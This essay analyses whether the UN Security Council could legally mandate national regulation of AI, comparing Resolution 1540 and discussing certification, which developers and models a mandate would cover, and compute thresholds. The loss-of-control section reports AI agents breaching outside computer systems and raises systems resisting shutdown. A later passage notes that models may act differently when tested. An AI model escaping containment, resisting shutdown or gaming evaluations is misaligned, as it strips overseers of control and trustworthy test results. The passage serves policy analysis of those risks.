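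Enforcement would be harder for AI than for aviation, because officials can inspect an aircraft when it lands, but a customs officer cannot tell which model was used to write a program or design a machine part. So many products now involve AI that a strict import ban would cover much of world trade. A workable ban would probably apply only to direct access to a model and to a few products built on it. Even then, people could download an open-weight model from an uncertified country.

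World trade law restricts import bans, but it has exceptions for safety and security, including for measures that states take to meet their obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace. Trager and colleagues think their system would fit these exceptions even without a Security Council mandate on AI. A binding mandate would make that easier to argue, at least if it required the trade restrictions themselves.

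The organization does not appear to exist yet. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to start setting it up at a global summit and to agree on its structure within six months. The first AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023, produced a declaration on risks but no certification body. Researchers still discuss the idea, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites it.

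The United States briefly adopted a similar measure on its own in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, with higher limits for governments that agreed to certain security measures. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The rule made access to chips conditional, as the certification proposal would, but one government set the conditions and could drop them at any time.

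### States with the leading developers or the chips

Losing access to foreign markets would hurt some states much more than others. Suppose an AI company in a small country makes 95 per cent of its sales abroad, while one in a large country makes 40 per cent. If certified states buy half of each company's exports and then ban them, the first company loses 47.5 per cent of its sales and the second loses 20 per cent. The large country can also retaliate, for example by imposing tariffs or withholding its technology.

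Refusing to certify the United States would also hurt the importing countries, whose companies and public services would lose some of the best available models while competitors elsewhere kept using them. The European Union is a large enough market to make American companies adapt the products they sell there, but that is different from persuading Washington to regulate everything those companies build. Trager and colleagues concede that if a key market left the system, others might follow until little of it remained.

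Threatening to withhold chips works best against countries that have to import them. The United States is not one of these, since American companies design most advanced AI chips, but it depends on Taiwan to manufacture them and on a Dutch company, ASML, for the most advanced machines used in their production. Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore put pressure on Washington, but both rely on it for their security. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022 because of military rivalry, so China already faces part of this penalty and has been developing its own chips. An offer to lift the restrictions might influence Beijing more than a threat to tighten them, but the offer would have to come from Washington.

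Trager and colleagues assume the countries with advanced AI industries have already begun to regulate them. Their system could work rather well for spreading those rules to other countries. If the United States and China adopted similar standards and enforced them at the border, a developer that moved to a third country to escape them would still need chips, customers or investors from one of the two.

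## Whether the Council may legislate for all states, and whether AI qualifies as a threat

An AI mandate would bind states only if the Security Council has the right to make general law for them. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members must carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter", and in 2004 many governments doubted that Resolution 1540 met that condition. Before issuing an AI mandate, the Council would also have to find under Article 39 that private AI development, or something connected with it, threatens the peace.

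### What makes a resolution legislative

The lawyer Stefan Talmon (2005), in *A Biztonsági Tanács mint világtörvényhozás*, the Hungarian translation of an article on the Council as world legislature, defines the duties in a legislative resolution as general, applying to an unknown number of future cases and usually having no end date. In Resolution 1390 of January 2002, the Council told states to freeze the funds of Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda, the Taliban and their associates. In the earlier Resolution 1373, it had used the same words about anyone who commits terrorist acts. States may need new laws to carry out either order, but Talmon considers only Resolution 1373 to be legislation.

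Besides Resolutions 1373 and 1540, Talmon counts Resolutions 1422 and 1487 as legislation. In these, the Council asked the International Criminal Court not to prosecute peacekeepers from countries that had not joined the court, for twelve months at a time. Many governments complained that the Council had not identified any threat to the peace that could justify the request, and only twelve Council members voted to renew it in 2003.

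The Council has continued to legislate. Resolution 2178 of September 2014 requires every state to make it a crime to travel abroad for terrorism, or to fund or organise such travel. All fifteen members voted for it and more than a hundred states co-sponsored it. But the Council did not define terrorism, so governments could write very broad offences. Hou (2023) also classes resolutions against migrant smuggling as Council legislation.

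### The case for a power to legislate

Article 39 covers "any threat to the peace" and does not mention particular countries or crises. The international lawyer Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that the Council may use Chapter VII only in a specific situation. Ahlström replies that this limit comes from the Council's past practice, not from the wording of Article 39. Talmon adds that the UN's purposes include preventing threats as well as removing them, so the Council must be able to deal with a general danger before it becomes a particular crisis.

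Article 41, on measures short of force, is similarly broad. In 1995, ruling in the case of Duško Tadić, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that the article requires only that the measures not involve armed force. Talmon also argues that if the Council can order states to freeze the funds of everyone behind one terrorist attack, it can order the same for everyone who commits such attacks. That step is larger than he suggests, because sanctions over one attack normally end when the dispute does, while a general law may stay in force for decades.

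The critics can cite Tadić too, because the judges said that the UN had no legislature in the technical sense and that the Council was not above the law.

Supporters also rely on how states received Resolution 1373. In January 2002, 37 states and the Palestinian observer spoke about it in the Council, and Talmon found that none objected to the Council legislating for all states. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador who chaired the committee on the resolution, had already said he was surprised by how receptive governments were. But these reactions came only a few months after the 11 September attacks, when few governments wanted to argue about the Council's powers.

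The unanimous vote for Resolution 1540 has less legal weight than supporters suggest, because the Council's fifteen members could not consent on behalf of other states. Unanimity did make it harder to dismiss the resolution as an American project.

### What India, Pakistan and others objected to

In the UN Security Council debate of 22 April 2004, Pakistan's representative, Munir Akram, said the first question was whether the Council had the right to prescribe legislation. He denied that the danger of private groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a threat to the peace within the meaning of Article 39. He also objected to giving oversight of non-proliferation to a body in which five states kept nuclear weapons and could veto any action.

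Six days later Pakistan voted for the resolution, but Akram still held that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", according to the Pakistan Mission to the UN's *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. He relied on the sponsors' assurance that they were filling a gap and leaving specific legislation to each state. This was a generous reading, since paragraph 2 requires states to adopt laws and lists the acts those laws must prohibit.

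India, which was not on the Council, feared that the Council would gain power at the General Assembly's expense. Its representative said that states should negotiate agreements on weapons, not have them imposed, and that India would not accept outside standards on matters for its parliament to decide. Yet India supported the resolution's aim and had sponsored two Assembly resolutions on keeping such weapons from terrorists. The *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* (India's Mission to the UN, 2004) described the draft as a further step in that process.

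These objections rest on the principle that states make international law by consent. Talmon answers that states consented through Article 25 when they joined the UN. Critics can reply that governments agreed to something like a police force, which would deal with dangers as they arose. Talmon holds that the Council's powers depend on the Charter's text, not on a general idea of its role. That is the better legal argument, but it does not settle whether governments ought to have more say.

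National parliaments have a particular reason to complain. A government normally needs its parliament's approval before a treaty binds the country, but Council legislation binds the country first and parliament then has to pass the law. Brazil asked for wording that respected the independence of national congresses.

Talmon accepts that the Council is unrepresentative but points out that it is equally unrepresentative when it authorises war, which surely needs at least as much democratic support as a rule on terrorist finance. A reader could equally conclude from this comparison that the Council has too much power over war.

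Several governments accepted the resolution as an exception. Algeria's representative said that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but that the Council could act because the threat was urgent and no binding standards existed. The Philippines also called the resolution exceptional. New Zealand called it a "stopgap measure" and wanted work on a treaty to start urgently. More than 22 years later, no single treaty covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons has replaced it.

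### Who decides whether the Council has gone too far

No court routinely reviews the Council's decisions, and lawyers dispute whether any court may do so. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that states must treat a resolution as valid unless the International Court of Justice takes up the question in a case before it. If each state could decide for itself whether a resolution was valid, Article 25 would have little binding force.

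The remaining checks are political. *UNSC and the Rule of Law* (2017), a report from New York University's Institute for International Law and Justice (IILJ), mentions challenges through the General Assembly and refusal by one or more states to comply. It advises the Council to use its extraordinary powers only for extraordinary purposes.

Ahlström suggests judging whether states accept a disputed resolution by how far they carry it out. Some lawyers go further and argue that general compliance can make up for the Council's initial lack of authority. In April 2006, 62 of the UN's 191 members had not sent a first report on Resolution 1540, and Ahlström considered acceptance far from universal. Nearly all of them have reported since. A government may report only because that is easier than arguing, but no large group of states still treats the resolution as void.

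The Council therefore probably has the power to legislate, based at least as much on what states have tolerated since 2001 as on the Charter's wording. But in 2004 states tolerated an emergency measure on a narrow subject, and that doesn't allow the Council to regulate whatever technology worries it.

### Testing Resolution 1540 against the limits

Even Talmon thinks the Council can legislate only if there is a genuine link between the duties it imposes and the maintenance of peace. For example, it could regulate payments connected with terrorism, but not banking in general. It could find that one country's excessive claim to coastal waters threatened the peace, but could not set the width of territorial waters for all states. Talmon also names proportionality and respect for existing treaties as possible limits. Opinio Juris' *Legislator of Last Resort* (2007), a paper on the Council's role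 in weapons proliferation, suggests the related condition of necessity in its title.

Resolution 1540 easily meets the requirement of a link to international peace. The Council's members had called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace in January 1992, and the Council repeated this in 1998 after India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices. Private individuals had also used nerve gas in Tokyo.

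Whether the resolution was necessary is less certain. Britain's representative argued that only the Council could act with enough speed and authority, while India wanted governments to build on the existing treaties. The Council produced a text quickly, but many states still lacked basic laws a decade later, so speed is a weaker argument than it seemed in 2004. A better argument is that the Council could bind countries that had chosen not to join the treaties, which New Zealand counted as one of the resolution's main benefits.

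The sponsors could defend the resolution as proportionate because states choose how to comply and face no automatic penalty. But South Africa warned that controls on materials with peaceful uses could affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics. The Philippines' representative observed that his country made none of these weapons but had the same obligations as countries that did. The lack of an end date is harder to defend, at least to governments that thought they were accepting a temporary measure.

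Paragraph 5 formally protects the three weapons treaties, but the resolution does less to protect the political bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most countries had agreed to forgo nuclear weapons partly because the five nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament, and Peru and South Africa objected that the draft concentrated on non-proliferation rather than disarmament. Ahlström notes that the preamble also slightly qualifies the treaties' protection of peaceful technology by adding that nobody should use such technology as a cover for proliferation.

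Article 26 may also limit the Council's power. Under it, the Council prepares plans for regulating armaments and submits them to UN members, which are free to reject them. Some lawyers conclude that the Council cannot impose general arms limits. Resolution 1540 mostly avoids this problem because it restricts what private actors may have, not how many weapons a state may keep.

### What the Council would have to find about AI

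Nothing in the UN Charter excludes AI. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) explains that the Charter's rules on force and security apply whatever technology is involved, and that a finding under Article 39 is more a political judgment than a legal one. The Council has treated some indirect causes of conflict as threats. In Resolution 2177 (2014), it determined that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security, although nobody was using the virus as a weapon.

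That precedent is weaker than it looks, because calling something dangerous is a much smaller step than ordering nearly 200 governments to legislate about it. The Council was dealing with one outbreak in countries recovering from war, and it did not invoke Chapter VII or order all states to pass health laws. In 2020 it was more cautious about COVID-19, saying only that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace.

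Lawyers and diplomats have done little work on how these rules apply to AI. In September 2026 the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* described the implications of AI for Article 39 as "underdeveloped". According to the center, this is because governments designed the Council to respond to identifiable actors and conduct that it could attribute to them, while AI-enabled conflict increasingly involves private companies and systems whose workings outsiders can hardly observe. The center recommends that the Council clarify how such dangers could amount to a threat to the peace.

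The Council would have to decide, for instance, whether a model's capabilities can make it a threat before anyone has misused it. It would also have to decide roughly how likely a catastrophe must be to count as a threat, and what to do when a company's system causes harm that nobody at the company intended.

The Council could act without declaring AI companies themselves a threat. In Resolution 1540 it found that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatened peace, and it imposed controls that also affected lawful laboratories and exporters. An AI mandate could name a particular danger, such as private groups using AI to make biological weapons, and require states to supervise the companies whose models might contribute to it. A finding that developing the most capable models is dangerous in itself would go much further.

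### The argument from misuse

An AI model could give someone who wants to cause mass deaths some of the knowledge they lack. Security Council Report, drawing on a 2025 report by the UN Secretary-General, warns that AI may help states and private groups obtain materials and information for biological weapons. If so, releasing a sufficiently capable model without safeguards could enable more people to attempt an attack.

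This argument has a solid legal starting point, because the Council already treats the spread of biological weapons as a threat to the peace. The Council would only need to find that some AI models make that danger worse, without deciding anything new about the nature of AI. The link to peace that Talmon requires would be fairly direct.

The Council would still need evidence that a model adds something important to what a person could find in a library or learn from a colleague. A warning that AI "may" help is weaker than the evidence the Council had about chemical weapons in 2004, by which time a private group had already used sarin. But waiting for a comparable attack with AI before acting would defeat the purpose of prevention.

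The risk of misuse also justifies only a limited mandate, covering models that give serious help with weapons, or perhaps with attacks on hospitals and power grids, but not requiring a licence for every large model. Resolution 1540 already covers assistance to private weapon makers, so opponents could say that states should first use the powers they have.

### The argument from loss of human control

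Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can't reliably stop or correct what it is doing. It can happen even if the developer has obeyed the law and the users mean no harm. Laws against terrorists would then be of little use, and a government would have to supervise how companies build, test and contain their systems.

Security Council Report notes that UN advisory bodies have considered extreme cases, including systems that nobody can contain and systems whose actions can no longer be attributed to any person, company or state. At least the early stages of this problem became less hypothetical in 2026, when AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) breached computer systems outside the organisations running them.

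A breach of this kind matters for Article 39 mainly because it can cross a border. If an AI agent run by an American company entered the control system of another country's power grid, officials there might be unable to tell whether the company had lost control of its software or the American government had ordered an attack. Security Council Report describes how hard it is to attribute ordinary cyber operations, even when investigators can trace them to a particular device. If the target's government guessed wrong and retaliated, an accident at a private company could start a conflict between states. Talmon's requirement of a reasonable connection with the use of force would then be much easier to meet.

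The 2026 breaches are better evidence of poor containment than of an AI system permanently escaping human control. Entering a database without permission is serious, but the system's operators may still be able to switch it off. Human hackers also regularly break into foreign systems, and the Council has not responded by ordering all states to regulate software companies. To justify a mandate, Council members would need reasons to expect that more capable AI systems could do much greater damage or resist shutdown.

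Supporters of early action can answer that the Council may have little time once such a system exists. Security Council Report makes a similar point about new technologies, whose risks may become visible only after they are widely used and harder to contain. But if a merely conceivable catastrophe were enough, the Council could regulate almost any new technology, and Talmon's limits would mean very little. A reasonable middle course would be to act on repeated failures that could plausibly grow worse, with duties aimed at those failures. The breaches might justify an order that states make developers secure their test systems and report escapes, but they are much weaker support for a worldwide limit on the size of models.

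### Why AI is a harder case than nerve gas

Frontier AI has many lawful uses. Companies, hospitals and schools use the same general-purpose models that a criminal might, whereas hardly anyone has a good reason to possess sarin. South Africa's 2004 worry about veterinary clinics would apply to much of the economy. A mandate covering AI in general would almost certainly be disproportionate, and one limited to a few very capable systems would need a definition that every government could apply.

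Governments and experts also disagree about the risk from AI. Article 39 does not require scientific agreement, and Pakistan's doubts about the urgency of the threat did not stop the Council from adopting Resolution 1540 in 2004. But everyone in that debate accepted that nerve gas and nuclear weapons were deadly, and disagreed mainly about who could get them. With AI, governments would also disagree about whether systems capable of causing a catastrophe exist or will exist soon.

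The Council is badly placed to judge whether AI qualifies as a threat. The NYU Center on International Cooperation reports that the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks. In 2024 Switzerland and other members persuaded it to issue a statement on taking account of scientific developments, but Security Council Report says that attempts to get regular analysis from the Secretary-General failed. The General Assembly established an independent scientific panel on AI in August 2025. If the panel clearly described a particular danger, a Council finding that it threatened peace would look less like the opinion of a few powerful governments.

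Some states question whether the Council should have any part in governing AI. In a joint statement on AI and security on 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece recalled the Council's responsibility for peace but took no position on governance, as the Stimson Center observed.

A further objection is that Resolution 1540 built on rules that states had already negotiated, and an AI mandate would have much less to build on. Because the weapons treaties existed, the Council could say in 2004 that it was closing a gap. Several provisions of the earlier Resolution 1373 likewise closely followed a treaty on terrorist financing that was not yet in force. No comparable treaty forbids private companies from training powerful models or sets conditions for doing so.

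This lack of a treaty does not make an AI mandate illegal, since Article 39 requires a threat to the peace, not an existing prohibition. Resolution 1540 also goes beyond the treaties in places, such as on means of delivery. But national bans on private possession of nuclear delivery systems have hardly spread. If governments respond to an AI mandate in the same way, it could lead to few new laws even if it is legal.

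Common standards may develop without a treaty. The NYU Center on International Cooperation argues that the Council's debates, together with General Assembly resolutions, are helping ideas such as "meaningful human control" become customary law, which arises from what states do and accept as legally required. Such standards would help a future mandate, but they develop slowly, and much of the discussion concerns military decisions rather than what a company must do before it releases a model.

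Conflict with existing treaties should be a smaller problem, since the Council could again promise not to alter them. Article 26 might become a serious obstacle if the mandate also limited armed forces' use of AI. A mandate that covered only private developers would mostly avoid that obstacle, but it would leave out any system a developer builds under a state's authority.

The risk of misuse can support a narrow AI mandate on much the same legal basis as Resolution 1540, provided the technical evidence is good. The risk of losing control of AI could also satisfy Article 39, but states would have to accept a larger role for the Council than they did in 2004. In either case, opponents would ask why governments had not first tried to negotiate a treaty. Supporters would need to show that a treaty would probably come too late or leave out countries where dangerous developers could work.

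### Order without a sovereign, or rule by five

National authorities apply Resolution 1540 to private people, so it creates a kind of order without a world government. Critics nevertheless see the five permanent members using the Council to rule everyone else. *Sovereignty and Coercion* (Koechler, 2025) describes the Charter as a system whose rules nobody can enforce against the main enforcers. Resolution 1540 does bind the five, and the United States and China must control private weapon dealers just as Nepal must. But the five kept their own nuclear arsenals and the ability to veto any penalty for failing to comply.

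The five permanent members cannot legislate alone. They need the votes of at least four of the ten elected members, so seven elected members can block a resolution by abstaining. After a resolution passes, the five depend on other countries' parliaments and officials to carry it out, and these can delay for years, as many did after 2004. These checks are less useful to a small country that relies on a permanent member for trade or protection.

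Much of the work under Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, fell on countries that had few controls and no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An even-handed AI mandate would impose its heaviest duties on companies in the United States and China, which both hold vetoes. Other governments might find that easier to accept than another set of rules aimed mainly at them.

The same two governments would, however, have great influence over the wording. They could agree to rules that let existing companies keep their strongest models but required newcomers elsewhere to get permission to build similar ones. India complained in 2004 that export controls had often denied technology to responsible countries, and such rules would give it good reason to complain again. They would also resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between five recognised nuclear powers and everyone else, but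 without the treaty's promise of disarmament.

Governments that would accept an AI mandate only as an emergency measure could ask for an end date, which Resolution 1540's main duties lack. If the mandate lapsed after five years, for example, the Council would have to justify it again, and states would have a reason to negotiate a treaty in the meantime. But any permanent member could then veto the renewal and free its own companies from the international duty. Without an end date, repealing the mandate would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could also veto.

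## Which developers and which AI systems a mandate would name

Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 requires states to prohibit non-State actors from developing, possessing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Most frontier AI developers, however, are lawful businesses. If the Security Council replaced those weapons with "frontier AI models", the ban could shut down most of the industry or leave nearly all of it unaffected, depending on whether an AI company with a government licence counts as a non-State actor.

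Paragraph 3 is easier to adapt, since it requires controls on goods and technology that companies may lawfully handle. The Stimson Center traces the resolution partly to worries about manufacturers, shippers and brokers who supplied goods and knowledge for weapons, so ordinary businesses were already a concern in 2004. An AI mandate would probably combine controls on most developers with a ban on a few activities.

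### Three developers under the 1540 definition

Resolution 1540 defines a non-State actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. If an AI mandate used the same definition, its effect on a large company training a model under a government licence would depend on the meaning of "lawful authority". If the phrase means permission, the company would not be a non-State actor and the mandate's ban would not apply to it. If it means acting on the state's behalf, the company would be a non-State actor, and its government would have to forbid the training it had licensed.

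Both readings have some support. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst's example of a non-State actor was a company that moves chemical weapons without its government's permission, which suggests that permission matters most. The law of state responsibility supports the other reading. As Maddocks explains in the *Virginia Journal of International Law*, a private body's conduct can count as the state's own if the law empowers it to exercise "elements of the governmental authority" and it is acting in that capacity. A private prison might meet that test, but a licensed taxi driver does not, and a licensed AI company looks more like the taxi driver. However, the test determines when a state must answer for somebody's conduct, not who counts as a non-State actor under Resolution 1540, so it doesn't settle the matter.

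A start-up that trains a similar model without a licence is a non-State actor on either reading, at least if its country requires licences. If the country has no licensing law, the start-up could claim to be acting lawfully, but that is not the same as acting under the state's authority, which presumably requires some decision by the state. If acting lawfully were enough, a country with no AI law would have no non-State actors to control and could comply by doing nothing.

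A programmer might also download an open-weight model and retrain it at home so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The publisher's open-source licence may allow this, but that is a private permission to use the publisher's work. Any government licence to release the model would cover the publisher, not everyone who downloads the files. The programmer is therefore a non-State actor on any sensible reading. It is less clear that changing a small part of somebody else's model counts as "developing" one, so a mandate would have to mention alteration or it could miss the people governments know least about.

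### Complying by licensing everyone

If a licence counts as lawful authority, the duty covers only developers that no state has approved. A government that wanted AI investment could license all applicants without reviewing them. It could then set long prison sentences for non-State actors that build frontier AI and truthfully report that it had found none, because the developers it had licensed would not count as non-State actors.

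Because the definition says "of any State", a developer licensed by one country would not be a non-State actor in any other country either. If it built a data centre abroad, the host government could regulate it but would have no duty under the mandate to do so. Shipowners have long registered their vessels in countries with light rules, and AI companies could choose where to be licensed in the same way.

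Resolution 1540 contains the same words, but the weapons treaties mostly close the gap, and AI has no such treaty. A party to the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, may not make biological weapons itself, so it cannot lawfully authorise a company to make them.

The simplest fix is to leave out the term "non-State actor". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does this in a draft treaty. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose leaders expect AI much more capable than humans to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. The draft has each state promise not to carry out training above certain limits and not to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" do so. This ban applies even to entities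 licensed by their own government. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve smaller training runs.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result through human rights law. It argues that states' duty to protect the right to life already requires them to take precautions against dangerous AI, whether a public body or a private company designs it. Governments could dispute this, since the danger is uncertain and many of the people at risk live in other countries. But a state that has such a duty would still have it after issuing licences.

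If the Council wanted to keep national licensing, it could set minimum conditions and declare that a licence that does not meet them gives no lawful authority. The Council would then have to agree on the conditions, which would be harder than agreeing on a definition.

### Armed forces and their contractors

A mandate limited to non-State actors would not cover an army or ministry that trained its own models, or a private company while it acted on a government's behalf. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so most of the leading American developers might be able to claim the exemption for some of their work.

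The contracts would exempt only some of what these companies did, because the definition depends on the activity. If a company trained a model for general sale and then adapted a copy for an army, only the adaptation would be exempt. But if the army paid for the original training, the company could argue that the whole project was under state authority. If the company later sold access to the same model, the mandate would cover the sale, but by then the model would already exist. A government that disliked the mandate could exempt almost any project by signing a contract for it.

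The military exemption is easier to defend if the main danger is terrorists using AI to make weapons, since an army can keep its models on secure computers and choose who uses them. It is much harder to defend if the danger is loss of control, because defence funding does not make a model easier to control, and military secrecy would leave fewer outsiders able to notice a problem.

Some proposals deliberately treat states separately. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and others, applies nonproliferation to "rogue actors" and deterrence to rival governments. States would keep AI chips, research secrets and model weights away from rogue actors, and would make sure that chips went to "legitimate actors for legitimate purposes". As Hatz (2025) describes the deterrent in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, each power could attack the others' most important AI infrastructure,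 and the threat might stop any of them from trying to dominate with superintelligence. If the Council exempted states and no such deterrent existed, nothing would restrain government projects.

Scher and colleagues allow no general exemption for governments. A state's own laboratories would have to obey the same limits as companies, and foreign inspectors could examine the code and data for any training run that needs approval. Military programmes would have to admit inspectors from rival countries. Governments have resisted much weaker measures. In November 2025, Russia and the United States opposed two resolutions in a General Assembly committee that called for more international scrutiny of military AI, according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

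A compromise would exempt military use of a model but cover its training by a private company, whoever pays for it. This would leave out government laboratories. As far as is publicly known, these laboratories train few if any of the strongest models, but a badly drafted mandate could encourage governments to move projects there.

### Defining the system by training compute

Even with the right developers in view, a mandate must separate dangerous AI from the software in a washing machine. The Council could use the amount of computation that went into training:

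> "Covered model" means an AI model that a developer trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training by the same developer.

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Officials can check for large training runs because these need thousands of expensive chips. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, and they use compute only as a substitute.

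Existing laws and proposals set widely different thresholds. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and a California law of 2025 use compute to determine which models carry extra duties, while the MIRI draft uses it to stop development.

| Rule | Operations | Consequence above the line |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²² | Inspectors must approve the training in advance |
| MIRI draft | 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Ban |
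| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Regulators presume systemic risk, which brings extra duties |
| California law | 10²⁶ | Developers must report serious incidents, and large ones must publish safety plans |

The highest MIRI limit is one hundredth of California's threshold. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the MIRI limit in mid-2025. They estimated that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that was close to the frontier at the time, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The MIRI draft would make training it illegal, although it used less than half the European threshold and one twenty-fifth of the Californian one.

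Training compute is a poor guide to some dangers. A fairly small model trained mainly on biological data might be more useful for making a weapon than a much larger general model. A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which does not increase its training compute.

A fixed computation threshold also goes out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. On that trend, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when the Council adopted its mandate would need about 10²⁵ after two years and 10²⁴ after four. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years' progress at the average rate. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary projects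 also cross the threshold. The clause would then cover models that nobody worries about and miss newer ones as capable as those it was meant for.

Altering an existing model takes so little computation that none of these limits would cover it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each word or fragment of text. Retraining a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 million fragments, which may be plenty to weaken its safeguards, would therefore take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a thousandth of the lowest MIRI threshold. Under guidelines from 2025, the European Commission generally treats someone who alters a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original computation, which is far more than the programmer at home would use.

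The Council could instead count the total computation used for the original model and all later changes. That rule would cover the programmer, but also a hospital that taught the same model its own abbreviations. Scher and colleagues accept that states cannot feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public. They intend their limit of 10²³ to prevent large improvements to old models, not small changes to their behaviour.

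A related approach is to define the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which member states would track the most advanced AI chips and keep them from countries outside the agreement. Chips are physical objects, so customs officers know how to handle them. But the agreement is mainly about which countries have chips, and that part would not restrict what a member's own companies train. Members would therefore also have to follow the safeguards of a new international AI agency.

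### Defining it by tested capabilities

The Council could define a dangerous model by the results of a test:

> "Covered model" means an AI model that, in tests meeting the Committee's current standard, gives a person without specialist training substantial help in making a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, beyond what public sources offer.

A mandate that selected AI systems by the danger they pose would cover dangerous models whatever they cost to train, including a small biological model, an open-weight model and a programmer's altered copy of a model. It would exclude a huge model that was harmless.

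The main weakness is timing, because nobody can run the test until the model exists, and by then someone may already have stolen or published it. A developer could also avoid the rules by not testing, so the clause would need to specify which models developers must test. Compute is a sensible way to choose them, since the figure is available before the model exists.

Test results can also be wrong. A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and a skilled user may later find capabilities the examiners missed. "Substantial help" also leaves room for judgment. If each state ran its own tests, a permissive government could set easy ones, which would recreate the licensing loophole.

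The wording would outlast a compute limit because it would still make sense after training methods changed, but the tests would go out of date. Punzi describes OpenAI's safety framework of late 2023, in which a "low" score for weapons meant that a model gave people about as much information as a search engine. By July 2025 the company was treating its new ChatGPT agent as "high" capability in biology, as a precaution. Examiners who used the same questions throughout such a period would probably learn little from the later results.

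If a closed model fails a weapons test, governments may have less than a year to react before a model of similar ability is free to download. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still only some months behind the leading closed ones. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if American companies paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models.

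This is also a reason not to put "frontier AI" in the legal definition. A model is no longer at the frontier once better ones appear, but it remains just as able to help with a weapon.

### Defining it by intended use

A definition by purpose would be closer to the original resolution:

> "Covered model" means an AI model that a person trains, alters or supplies for the purpose of making or using a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

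The Chemical Weapons Convention uses purpose in a similar way. It covers any toxic chemical unless the chemical is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. Governments therefore have not had to amend the definition each time a chemist invented a new poison. An AI clause based on purpose could stay in force for decades.

A mandate defined by the developer's purpose would cover someone who builds a model for a terrorist group. Like Resolution 1540, it would not require proof of a political motive. But it would miss nearly all frontier AI, because companies build general-purpose models for commercial sale rather than for weapons. It would also exclude a programmer who removes a model's safeguards out of curiosity, even if a terrorist later used the modified model.

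The clause would not prevent accidents. Scher and colleagues make this point about a treaty protocol that bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The protocol would not stop anyone from making a blinding laser by mistake. A company could likewise lose control of a system it built for an ordinary purpose.

### Defining it by a list of activities

Instead of defining a model, the Council could name what developers may not do without permission:

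> "Covered activity" means training an AI model above the limit in the Annex, publishing the weights of a model that fails a weapons test, removing such a model's safeguards, or using AI systems to carry out AI research listed in the Annex.

A list of covered activities can apply a different test at each stage of a project. It also fits the way Resolution 1540 treats actors, since the same company would be covered for some of its activities and not for others. A programmer who removed a model's safeguards would be covered, but a hospital that added its own abbreviations to a model would not.

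Research is the most contentious item. Scher and colleagues want to ban some of it because better methods would otherwise make limits on compute useless. If the computation needed for a dangerous model kept falling, ordinary home computers would eventually be enough. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that states should prevent the spread of AI systems that could do the forbidden research themselves, and secure the algorithms and data that AI companies already hold. A mandate covering all of this would restrict what scientists may investigate and publish, including much work with no direct connection to a weapon.

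Lists miss whatever their drafters did not think of, so somebody has to update them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agrees on export controls for arms and dual-use goods, decides by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to the group's lists on its own. The 1540 Committee also works by consensus, so if it kept the AI list, a single member could block updates to it.

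### What the superintelligence agreement covers

Scher and colleagues combine all these methods. Their draft treaty covers artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI with mental abilities so far above human ones that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so they add a presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever their real purpose. Officials can't assess capability and intent in time, but they can often assess compute, and the presumption lets them act on that.

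The draft also defines "dangerous AI activities" as anything that substantially increases the risk that somebody will create superintelligence, including early steps. Separate articles cover the details, including the training limits and the restrictions on research. Training runs above 10²² operations may use only approved methods from a list kept by a technical body. The technical body can also make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

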